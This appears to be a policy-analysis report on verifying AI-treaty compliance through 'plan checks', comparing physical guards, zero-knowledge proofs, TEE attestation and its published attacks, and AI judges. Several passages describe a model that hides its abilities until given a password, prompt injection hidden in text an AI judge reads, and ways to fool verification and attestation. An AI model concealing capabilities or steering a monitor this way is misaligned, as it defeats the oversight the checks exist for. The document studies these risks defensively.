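The most obvious objection is that this approach still needs guards. Cankaya agrees and calls physical security a prerequisite. The states would continuously watch the perimeter, the cables, and everyone who enters, including what they touch. The rival's sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals but could transmit only an alarm.

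The rival also needs the guards because its computer stands in the ministry's building. If the ministry could open the computer unnoticed, it might steal the signing key, as it might with a TEE. But the design removes the need to prove that a chip had not been tampered with before it arrived. Guards watching a door and a cable couldn't prove that, because they can't see an altered dopant.

Both states must still trust the splitters, one-way links, enclosures and sensors they share, so it would be an exaggeration to say the design needs "no mutually trusted hardware". These parts are much easier to inspect than a processor, but the states would also have to install them correctly, and Cankaya doesn't yet have a procedure for that.

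A state's own computer isn't automatically safe either, because it may have ordinary bugs and an attacker could practise on a copy of the whole system before trying the real one. Cankaya replies that a treaty member who cheats wants to stay hidden. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. The states can therefore combine several imperfect defences, since an attacker has to get past all of them every time.

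This argument works better for the rival than for the ministry. If the ministry cheats repeatedly, the rival has many chances to catch it, but the rival may need to steal a plan only once, and the ministry can't make it forget the plan. The argument also assumes that the states can tell cheating from accidents. A mismatch could come from sabotage, a programming mistake or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and the states would need an agreed way to find out which. Cankaya leaves that procedure largely unspecified.

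Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared sites from their scheme. No plan check covers such sites, so this objection is not a reason to prefer TEEs or a neutral facility.

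## The case for zero-knowledge proofs

Every design so far puts the ministry's plan into a machine that the rival also relies on, and needs chip keys, guards or a sealed room to keep the plan from leaking. With a zero-knowledge proof, the plan never leaves the ministry's own computers, and the rival receives only the proof, a file it can check on its own computer. Tampering with its own machines won't help the ministry make a valid proof for a plan that breaks the rules.

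In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares zero-knowledge proofs with trusted hardware, rerunning the model, and statistical tests. Solberg argues that only a proof relies on cryptographic assumptions alone and lets anyone check it at any later time. A third state could check the proof file ten years after the ministry made it, whereas a chip's signature on a verdict becomes doubtful once someone extracts the chip's key.

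### The statement to be proved

The ministry has already published its commitment C, and both sides know the four rules and the two lists. The ministry has to prove this:

There is a plan P and a random string r such that H(r, P) = C and P obeys rules 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Completeness means that a ministry whose plan obeys the rules, for example with a limit of 3 million tokens, can make a proof that the rival will accept. Soundness means that a ministry with a limit of 8 million tokens can't do so, except with a tiny probability. Solberg puts that probability at 2^−103, or about 1 in 10^31, for Sable's interactive proof. Zero knowledge means that the rival learns only that the statement is true. Formally, a proof has this property if someone who had never seen the plan, but could choose the rival's random challenges in advance, could fake everything the rival sees.

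Taken literally, the statement is too weak. The string r has 256 bits, and if the hash does too, each possible plan has on average one r that produces C. Some compliant plan therefore almost certainly fits C, whatever the ministry really committed to. Nobody could ever find such a plan and its r, so the proof has to show that the ministry knows a suitable P and r, a stronger property called knowledge soundness. Song (2026) describes the same problem in *FlashProve-Next*, a system for proving how a language model produced its answers. Under an earlier design, the claim that a consistent record existed was trivially true.

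### Turning rules into equations

Proof systems work on equations, so programmers first have to rewrite the rules. For rule 1, they could number the approved models from 1 to 40 and call the plan's model m. The rule becomes

(m − 1)(m − 2) … (m − 40) = 0

which holds only if m is on the list. Rule 2 works the same way with 50 halls. For rule 3, the plan could have one digit for each kind of weapon, and all four digits would have to be 1.

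Rule 4 is an inequality, so proving it takes slightly more work. If L is the daily limit, the ministry shows that 5,000,000 − L can be written with at most 23 binary digits. For a limit of 3 million, the difference is 2 million, which has 21 digits. For a limit of 8 million, the difference is negative, so it can't be written this way.

This check can fail because these systems use arithmetic that starts again from zero at a fixed prime number, as a clock does at twelve. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433. If a ministry set a limit L of 2,129,706,433 tokens, the subtraction would wrap around to 6 million, which fits in 23 binary digits. The proof would be valid even though the limit was about 400 times too high. To prevent this, the proof must also show that L itself has at most 23 binary digits. Solberg attaches bounds to every equation in Sable to rule out this kind of error, and the two states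 would have to review their equations just as closely.

FlashProve, which the company Anthropic released in November 2026, belongs to a family of systems that build a proof from hashes and error-correcting codes. In simplified form, the ministry would do the following:

1. List every number the check uses, including the plan, r and the intermediate steps of the hash, and add some random numbers.
2. Stretch the list with an error-correcting code, so that one false number changes most of the longer list.
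3. Commit to the longer list.
4. Hash the commitment to pick a hundred or more positions, and reveal the list at those positions.

The rival tests the equations at the revealed positions. To pass, a cheat would have to be lucky at nearly all of them. The random numbers from the first step disguise the revealed entries, so the rival learns nothing about the plan from them.

### Why a plan is cheap to prove and a model is not

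For the ministry's four rules, most of the computation goes into proving the hash. Solberg's system needs 2.8 microseconds of GPU time to prove the equations for one 64-byte step of a common hash function. A 4-kilobyte plan needs about 64 steps, which take roughly 0.2 milliseconds, plus the fixed work that any proof involves.

FlashProve-Next contains something close to a plan check. Each proof opens a hidden configuration that includes the system prompt, the rule for choosing words and tables describing the model. Song estimates that this adds about 400,000 entries to the list, compared with 1.47 billion in a whole proof about one reply from a small model. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of entries, the configuration accounts for about an eighth of a second of a 450-second proof.

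The rest of that time goes to the model, because the proof has to cover all of its arithmetic. *NanoZK* (2026) puts a single pass through GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, at more than 100 million multiplications. Some operations, such as turning scores into probabilities, aren't sums or products, and systems such as Sable handle them with large lookup tables. For 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion list entries and 700 billion lookups. These don't fit in the memory of the GPU or the computer around it.

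The computation needed for these proofs has nevertheless fallen quickly. Song reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one inference by a 13-billion-weight model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. Nine months later, FlashProve handled a model with 400 billion weights.

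| System | Hardware | Model | Proving speed | Cost relative to ordinary inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | One A100 GPU | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per inference | Thousands of times |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | One H100 GPU | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens per second | 72–94 times |
| Sable (November 2026) | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41–50 times |
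| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | One RTX 6000D GPU | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds of GPU time for one reply | About 103 times |

The last column gives only a rough comparison, because each system measured ordinary inference differently. FlashProve's speed also depends on proving 24 requests together. A single request runs at 17 tokens per second, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about a minute, whereas an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

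Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, and therefore recommends the system for public models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that people in cryptocurrency often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean only that a proof is short. The ministry would be better off with no proof than with a short one that leaked the plan.

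FlashProve does hide the weights, and it is fast enough for a modest heavy check. If each of the rival's 200 requests, with its answer, fits into the 1,024 tokens that FlashProve can handle, one H100 would need about half an hour to prove them all. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to verify on an ordinary 24-thread processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The rival would receive about 3.8 gigabytes and spend nearly an hour checking it. Models that reason at length before they answer would quickly exceed the 1,024 tokens.

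### Proving the model that actually runs

A proof needs exact whole numbers, while AI chips normally calculate with rounded decimals. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the original model with an integer version and prove what that version computes. Song objects that the integer version isn't the model the provider runs.

Solberg notes that FlashProve's integer model chose a different next word from the 16-bit original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. These differences add up over a whole answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from conventional inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest ministry might therefore be unable to prove an honest answer, and Song shows that these failures could gradually reveal information about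 the hidden calculation.

Solberg's solution is to use the integer version for real work too. This loses some accuracy, but a ministry might accept the loss. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

Song, an independent researcher with no stated link to Anthropic, instead leaves the original model unchanged. FlashProve-Next records the numbers passing between the model's parts as it runs normally, then commits to the record and picks random pieces of the calculation to check. The proof recalculates each piece's output from the recorded inputs and checks that it differs from the recorded output by no more than rounding could explain. Because every piece starts from recorded inputs, rounding differences don't build up across pieces. In tests on five models, the method didn't wrongly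 reject any of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows.

Checking samples makes this affordable but leaves a gap. If at least half of the calculation in a group is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is

0.5^105 ≈ 2.5 × 10^−32

and even a cheat who retried 2^64 times would almost certainly fail. But someone who falsified just under half of the calculation, or just under half of the words, could pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

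Song chose these thresholds to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. The result of a heavy check can depend on such a change. A model about to start a dangerous answer with "Sure" may refuse if someone changes that word to "Sorry". In a 300-token answer, changing one token alters a third of 1 per cent of the output, far below any of Song's thresholds. A treaty that tested refusals would do better with an exact proof of an integer model, provided the ministry also deployed that model.

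### Secret tests and hidden rules

The proofs hide the ministry's secrets from the rival, but the ministry can't prove that its plan obeys a rule it hasn't seen, because it does the calculation and needs all the inputs. *NanoZK* states this limit explicitly. Its method can hide a user's request from an auditor, but not from the provider that runs the model.

The two sides can solve part of the problem by having the ministry commit to its plan and model before the rival reveals its 200 requests. The ministry then proves how the committed model answers them. But the rival has then given a foreign state 200 requests about biological weapons and can't use them again. With FlashProve, the rival also sees the answers. To hide the answers, the ministry would have to prove that another program had counted the refusals correctly, and that program would probably be a language model too.

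Secure multi-party computation would let both sides keep their inputs secret. Each side splits its secret into random-looking shares, and their computers exchange messages to calculate on the shares, revealing only the verdict. The rival could hide its tests and even its rules, and the two states wouldn't need a shared machine. Pal and colleagues note that these messages account for much of the overhead, though one such method, with a few test tokens added to catch cheating, was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof for one pass through Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. That comparison predates FlashProve and assumes that the weights are public. The overhead would be small for four light rules, but both sides would have to stay connected throughout, and a third state would get no proof it could check itself.

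### When a proof could replace the machine

The ministry's four light checks suit a zero-knowledge proof well because the rules are public and there is very little arithmetic. The states could do without an attested chip, a neutral building or an audit room, but each would still have to trust its own software. An error in the rival's verifier might let a false proof through, and an error in the ministry's prover might leak the plan. FlashProve's developers proved the security of their protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. According to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and the prover has no formal checking at all. The rival could at least write its own verifier from the published protocol, and the ministry its own prover.

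A proof can't replace physical evidence. Under rule 2, it can show that Hall 31 is on the list, but not that the model runs there. Song says that even a proof about a finished answer shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation, not which GPU did the work. The states would still need attestation or inspection to establish where the model runs and on which chips.

A proof about the plan also doesn't show that the ministry uses that plan. Proofs about individual answers would help, because FlashProve-Next can tie an answer to a committed model and a hidden system prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But these proofs cover only the answers the ministry submits for proof.

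For a heavy check with secret tests, the states would still need a shared machine to keep their secrets from each other, unless they used multi-party computation. They could have the machine produce a proof with its verdict, so that someone who broke into the chip might steal the plan or the tests but couldn't forge a pass. The proof would help the rival more than the ministry, which mainly fears theft.

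## Does attestation hold when a state has the machine in its hands?

Intel and AMD designed their trusted execution environments (TEEs) for cloud customers, who worry mainly about hackers and dishonest staff at the cloud company. In a plan check, the attacker may be a state that owns the building, employs the technicians and can study the machine for months. Supporters of commercial chips think attestation is good enough to start with, while supporters of joint inspection expect it to fail once either side is alone with the machine. Attacks published since late 2024 mostly support the case for inspection, but they don't show how well the same chips would resist attack in a guarded room.

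The company that owns a cloud server usually also runs its hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines, explains that AMD assumes this company may misuse the hypervisor but won't attack the hardware. If the plan-check machine stood in the ministry's building, the rival would have to assume that the ministry wouldn't attack the hardware either.

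### What a valid report proves

If the TEE works, a valid report means that a genuine chip with a known firmware version started the approved code.

A valid attestation report doesn't prove that the chip is untouched, because a chip that someone has altered or is spying on can still sign one. The code could also be flawed, since the measurement would still equal M if the programmers on both sides had overlooked a mistake in rule 4. And a report from one machine tells inspectors nothing about any other machine the ministry may own.

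An ordinary report also doesn't show who controls the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attacker who passes off a server on their own workbench as one in a well-run data centre. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a related weakness in how some services combine attestation with an encrypted connection. A customer could check a legitimate server and then unknowingly send data to a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products included WhatsApp's private AI system, which supporters of commercial TEEs cite as a success.

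### Nine attacks in two years

A TEE is supposed to keep data secret, stop outsiders from altering it (integrity) and produce reports that nobody can forge (attestation). The table lists nine attacks that broke at least one of these guarantees, newest first. SEV-SNP is AMD's product, while TDX and the older SGX are Intel's.

| Attack | What failed | Access needed | Products | Maker's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
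| Mior (November 2026) | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a plug-in device | SEV-SNP | Fixes under way |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Secrecy | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Fixes under way |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Integrity; on TDX also secrecy and attestation | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | TDX, SGX, SEV-SNP | Outside the threat model |
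| Fabricked (April 2026) | Secrecy, attestation | Control of the server's software | SEV-SNP | Fixed |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Integrity | Control of the server's software | SEV-SNP | Fixed |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Secrecy, attestation | Physical access | TDX, SGX, SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's GPU attestation | No fix planned by Intel or AMD |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Secrecy, attestation | Physical access | SGX | Outside the threat model |
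| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Secrecy, integrity | Physical access | SGX, SEV-SNP | Outside the threat model |
| BadRAM (December 2024) | Secrecy, attestation | Access to the memory modules | SEV-SNP | Fixed |

Intel and AMD exclude most physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason for not fixing TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the companies gave a similar answer to Battering RAM. That position is defensible for a company selling to cloud customers, but it means the makers don't claim to offer the protection that a plan check in a hostile building would need.

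Mior, by contrast, broke a guarantee that AMD does make. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes a software-only attack, and AMD explicitly treats the start-up firmware as untrusted. The team at ETH Zurich read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. The team tried Mior on only one processor, from AMD's recent Zen 5 generation, but thinks the two generations before it may also be vulnerable. A state that owns the server would have all the access the attack requires.

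Physical attacks have become cheap. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts for its attack at $159, not counting research and assembly. An attacker can install the device in minutes and then carry out the attack entirely through software. The paper lists data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by law enforcement or a government as ways to reach the hardware. When KU Leuven, the university behind much of this work, announced the Battering RAM attack, it also mentioned large-scale government surveillance and said the attack leaves no trace.

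The researchers ran these tests in a laboratory on machines they controlled. That offers most cloud customers some reassurance, but a ministry that held a plan-check machine would have much the same control over it as the researchers had over theirs, and more money to spend on an attack.

The results differ between products. DDRop forged attestation only on Intel's TDX, and its effects on AMD's chips were more limited. The four of the nine attacks that need little or no physical access are all on AMD's product, but this may reflect which chips the researchers chose to study. None of the nine breaks into a GPU directly. NVIDIA's attestation failed in TEE.fail because it relied on the processor beside the GPU, as SecurityWeek explains. A heavy check that combines reports from both chips would have the same weakness.

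### A false verdict and a stolen plan

A stolen attestation key mainly harms the rival, because the ministry can use it to forge a verdict. A leak harms the ministry. If the rival reads the machine's memory during an honest check, the report and the verdict are still genuine, so the ministry may never find out.

The rival can recover from a stolen key more easily than the ministry can from a leaked plan. If the rival discovers that the ministry has a stolen key, it can reject every verdict signed with that key and demand new checks. The ministry cannot make a leaked plan secret again, and could make it obsolete only by changing models, moving to another hall and reorganising its users.

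An attacker can also use a key stolen from one machine to forge reports about another. If the two states accept a report from any genuine chip of the right type, the ministry can buy an identical server, attack it in private and use its key. The guards around the official machine would see nothing unusual, because the ministry wouldn't need to touch it.

### Which failures an update can repair

Updates can usually repair flaws that an attacker exploits through software. AMD issued updates for StackWarp, which affected five generations of its processors (The Hacker News, 2026). AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the firmware versions that fix Fabricked and the version number that a repaired chip includes in its attestation report, so the two states could reject any report with a lower number.

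But a machine can pass that test and still be vulnerable. AMD released the main fixes for Fabricked in November and December 2025, months before that attack became public, but they didn't stop Mior, which used a separate flaw. AMD's first firmware update for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, and the company planned to send server makers the complete platform update in December. A fully updated server was therefore vulnerable for much of 2026. Some of the same researchers had earlier found RMPocalypse, a flaw in how SEV-SNP starts up, so they broke this part of the product three times in just over a year.

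Some attacks that need physical access can also be fixed. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reported that BadRAM needed less than $10 of equipment, and the server maker MiTAC Computing lists firmware versions that contain the fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* shows that the company has released updates for an attack it considers outside its threat model.

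TEE.fail, WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop are harder to repair. They exploit design limits in how server processors protect data held in separate memory modules. Sakurai writes that fixing TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai therefore considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that a simple software patch won't stop DDRop.

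A light check might avoid these particular attacks. Server chips are vulnerable because they have to encrypt huge amounts of memory very quickly. The ministry's plan and the two treaty lists take up only a few kilobytes, so a small security processor could keep them and its keys inside the chip. A heavy check couldn't do this because it uses a language model, which is far too large to fit.

A chip can leak data even if the data never leaves it. In 2026 a researcher used an optical probe to recover part of the encrypted contents of an older AMD programmable chip without touching it, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. AMD said the attack was outside the threat model and advised customers at high risk to consider protective enclosures. In November 2026 it announced programmable chips with a layer of sensors that detects tampering and can stop the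 chip from starting. These aren't server processors, but a check that needs little computing power doesn't require one. AMD says the new chips are tamper-resistant, not tamper-proof, and doesn't expect samples until the second half of 2027.

Other side channels depend on how the checking program behaves. Researchers have traced which parts of memory a virtual machine on Intel's TDX uses. In AMD's *TDXRay*, the company replied that such leaks are known and outside its threat model, and advised programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. That is easy to do for the ministry's four rules, since the program can compare the plan with all 40 approved models even if the first one matches. It is much harder for a language model, whose answers vary in length.

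### Signatures that a chip can't replace

Attestation can also fail without an attack on any chip, if someone finds a weakness in the mathematics of its signatures. AMD's processors, for example, sign their SEV-SNP reports with ECDSA P-384. An update can't replace a signature scheme that is built into hardware. Even where new firmware could add a better scheme, the chip checks the firmware's signature to confirm that it is genuine, so an update can't safely repair the scheme used to check updates.

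The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, makes this concern more pressing. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the American agency NIST, which are designed to resist both ordinary and future quantum computers.

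The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so it isn't evidence that anyone can forge an attestation report. But its assurance about the post-quantum standards doesn't cover ECDSA, which isn't one of them. Both companies support the US government's call to move faster to the new standards, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Two states choosing a plan-check machine now would have good reason to ask for post-quantum signatures.

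A post-quantum signature scheme can still be vulnerable. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but the attack shows why it is risky to build a new scheme into a chip that has to last for many years.

Signatures and encryption also need to stay secure for different lengths of time. The chip's signature has to be secure when the parties check the report, and for longer if they want to rely on the signed verdict later. The encryption has to protect the plan for as long as the plan is sensitive, because someone may record the ministry's messages now and decrypt them in ten years. The checking program creates its own encryption keys, so the states can use a post-quantum method for these even on an old chip. If inspectors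 from both sides were present, they could watch the software being loaded and copy the new public key directly from the machine, so they would depend less on the chip's signature.

### How much the defences help

Guards are the most useful defence, because they keep attackers from reaching a machine and attaching anything to it. Joint custody also helps against attacks such as Mior if both states approve the hypervisor and start-up firmware and neither can change them alone. Joint custody can't undo tampering from before the machine arrived, though inspectors might at least find an extra circuit board.

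The states also need to know that a report comes from the guarded machine. In Sakurai's solution, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's identity number. A remote party then checks that the number in the attestation matches the certificate. This makes a key stolen from another server useless, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in a prototype.

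Sakurai assumes the organisation is honest and keeps attackers away from its machines, so a certificate from the ministry alone wouldn't reassure the rival about a server in the ministry's basement. For a plan check, both states could sign the certificate after inspecting the machine together.

Ansari argues that hardware for AI treaties should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because nobody can make it completely tamper-proof. Like tamper-evident enclosures, such hardware would protect the rival from a false verdict but wouldn't keep the ministry's plan secret.

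Frequent challenges can still miss tampering. If someone switches the machine off to install a device, a gap in the answers may reveal it, but a device installed before the first challenge causes no gap. Someone with a stolen key can also answer from another computer for as long as they need to. Challenges therefore work best on a machine that both sides have inspected and whose processor they have registered.

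Using chips from several makers helps if the makers don't share a weakness. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each of three machines, and the chances are independent. If every machine holds the whole plan, the chance of a leak is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent

With secure multi-party computation, each machine could hold only a random-looking share of the plan. If all three shares are necessary to reconstruct it, the chance falls to

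0.1³ = 0.1 per cent

But the published attacks make the assumption of independence doubtful. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD, and a host who can attack one machine can probably attack the two beside it. If one method breaks all three, splitting the plan gives almost no extra protection. The states would do better to put the machines in different countries and choose designs with as little in common as possible.

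If the machine deletes the plan and its encryption keys after each check, a later break-in won't expose earlier messages. Attestation keys change less often, but Sakurai notes that they change when the maker updates a chip's trusted firmware. If the states require the newest version, keys stolen from older versions stop working. These measures don't stop a host who has prepared the attack in advance and reads the plan during the check.

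### What would settle the question

There is already strong published evidence that attestation does not hold on a current server left alone in a hostile state's building. University researchers with modest budgets have forged attestation reports and read protected memory. A state should assume that its rival can do at least as well. Chip makers would have to include physical attacks in their threat models and sell processors that withstand them in independent tests to change this conclusion.

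There is much less evidence about guarded machines, because the published attacks start with access that guards are meant to prevent. The two states could gather more by loading made-up plans onto several machines and paying outside teams to try to steal a plan or forge a verdict. Some teams would get a machine to keep, while others would get only the access of a host, a repair technician or a single dishonest inspector. The states would record how long each attack took, what it cost and whether the guards noticed.

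Success by even one team would show that a particular arrangement was unsafe, but failures would be harder to interpret. If 20 comparable, independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, since

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Intelligence agencies might also know methods that the outside teams didn't, and would have little reason to reveal them. The states would therefore need to repeat the tests as new attacks appeared, and include specialists who had examined both the chips and the room around them.

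## Can a program judge a plan, and what do its verdicts reveal?

A machine that nobody can break into may still run a program that can't determine whether a plan obeys a rule. The program's verdicts can also gradually reveal the plan, even if each one is correct. How serious these problems are depends mostly on how the two states write the rules and how often they let each other request a verdict.

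### What code can and can't test

| Kind of rule | Example | What a program can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists and numbers | Only the 40 approved models may run | Whether the plan obeys the rule |
| Banned subjects | No help with biological weapons | Whether the plan contains the ban, and how the model answers a sample of requests |
| Purpose and context | Only defenders may search software for weak points | Whether the plan restricts such requests to certain users |

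Programs handle lists and numbers best. Cankaya describes checking a model against an approved list as unambiguous, but deciding whether to approve a new model, or whether an answer is evidence of a forbidden use, takes judgement. Checking rules 1, 2 and 4 of the ministry's treaty requires only lists and numbers.

Even an exact rule can fail to serve its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the concern behind it, which takes a separate analysis. Rule 4 allows each user 5 million tokens a day, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon might need only a few thousand. A ministry that wanted to give an analyst 8 million could also open two accounts in the analyst's name, unless the treaty defines a user as a person.

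Rule 3 is harder for a program to check because it concerns subject matter. Suppose the ministry's system prompt contains the sentence "Never help with biological weapons" and, forty lines later, exempts the staff of one laboratory. A program that searched only for the required sentence would pass the plan. The states could prevent this by banning free text and requiring the ministry to build its prompt from clauses both sides had approved. Harack and colleagues also mention a rule limiting a model to one language, which would stop users from evading the safeguards by writing in a rare one.

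A heavy check would catch a model that ignored the ban, but it could miss the kind Harack and colleagues describe, which hides its abilities until someone enters a password. Such a model could refuse all 200 of the rival's requests and still help anyone who knew the password. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so the rival wouldn't find it by guessing. Inspecting the training code and data might reveal it, but the ministry may consider those even more sensitive than its plan.

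Rules about a user's purpose are the hardest to automate. A security tester and a thief may send the same request and get the same answer, so a program can't tell them apart by reading the exchange. It needs something else to test, such as a certificate from an agreed authority. The plan check could then confirm that the plan allows only certificate holders to make such requests.

Someone would still have to decide who deserves a certificate, and two rival states may never agree on this. The ministry's security team might look for flaws in an operating system that both countries use. The team could use each flaw it found to protect its own computers or attack the rival's.

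### Trusting a check that is partly hidden

Both sides can read the public parts of the checking program. But in a heavy check, the ministry may want to hide the code that runs its model, and the rival may want to hide its requests and the code that scores the answers, so each side would have to accept something it can't read.

Researchers were studying how to check hidden code well before anyone proposed plan checks. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes a compiler that adds safety checks to a secret program. A small public program inside the TEE confirms that all these checks are present before it lets the secret program run. The public program has about 2,000 lines of code, few enough to review closely. The added checks slowed programs by about 20 per cent on average. Older methods required a full mathematical proof, which could be 1,000 times as long as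 the program.

Trask and colleagues propose restricting blacked-out code to approved operations, though they couldn't fully apply this in their test of Google's Gemini model. Even the most secret program consists of small steps that aren't secret, such as adding two lists of numbers, so the two sides can approve the steps without seeing the program.

Both methods deal with leaks, but neither shows what the hidden code is for. A hidden scoring program could use only approved operations and still count every answer as a refusal. To guard against this, the states could mix a few hundred answers that both had already labelled in with the real ones, so that the program couldn't treat them differently.

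The requests themselves could also be used to extract the ministry's secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test of whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in the Prover's military. The treaty requires the ministry's model to refuse at least 190 of the 200 requests, so the model fails if it gives 11 helpful answers. The rival could replace 11 requests about weapons with pictures of camouflaged vehicles. If the model refused everything else and the scoring program counted any helpful answer as a failure to refuse, the verdict would show whether the model had recognised the vehicles.

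A reviewer from a neutral country could make this riskier by reading a random sample of the requests. If the reviewer read 40 of the 200, the chance of missing all 11 pictures would be about 8 per cent. However, the rival would have to trust the reviewer with those 40 requests, and the reviewer might not recognize a subtler substitution.

Any test of the tests would itself need checking. Harack and colleagues call this the "who watches the watchers" problem and offer only partial remedies. States could publish programs that screen secret tests for suspicious content, though the rival could, with effort, design its tests to get past them. The machine could also replace some of the secret tests with public requests of the kind the rival says it is using. If the results changed sharply, the rival had probably misdescribed its tests.

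The ministry could prepare its own secret checks and reveal them only after the rival had committed to its requests. Each check would work only once, since the rival could prepare for it the next time.

As a last resort, the ministry could refuse to run a test. Other states might take this as a sign of cheating if the test seemed reasonable, but the rival may be unable to show that it is without revealing the test. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth over which tests are acceptable, and say it is unclear where this would end.

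### An AI as the judge

An AI model might be able to apply rules that are too loosely worded for ordinary code. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using one as a trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs, and the model keeps no memory of the exchange. To check a plan, the parties could prompt the model to judge whether the plan lets anyone except defenders search for weak points, and allow it to answer only "yes" or "no". Its answer could then reveal at most one bit of information, even if the model made a mistake.

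The model might still give the wrong answer. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, partly because nobody can translate every ordinary sentence into an exact mathematical function. The ministry also writes the text the model reads, so it could hide instructions there to sway the verdict (prompt injection).

Full attestation requires both sides to know exactly which model is running, so Shumailov and colleagues expect that a judge inside a TEE would in practice have public weights. The ministry could then try thousands of wordings of its plan on its own copy of the judge until one passed. The states could make this harder by having the ministry commit to its plan before they drew the judge's model and prompt at random from a large pool.

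*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which the Verifier questions an AI auditor that can read the Prover's secret files inside a TEE. The Verifier has a fixed quota of questions and chooses each one after seeing the last answer. According to Cankaya, the auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". At the end, the auditor writes a record of the questions and its reasoning, encrypted so that only the Prover can read it. A ministry that failed the check could find out why without telling its rival. But the ministry would also see every question, so this kind of record wouldn't suit a check with secret tests.

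Companies already use AI to look for misuse, but they don't always let it decide how to respond. Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately keeps the findings of Clio, its tool for analysing how people use its models, separate from automated enforcement.

AI can also be part of the plan that the program checks. A plan might include a promise that every request and answer will pass through a particular AI filter, and a program can easily confirm that the promise is there. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, show how to prove that such a filter actually ran. They put a secret AI agent and a public filter in the same TEE, and the chip signs a statement that ties each response to the filter. The researchers simulated 210 attacks by altering the filter, the chip's report or the response, and users detected the tampering every time.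 The TEE slowed the system by 34 per cent on average.

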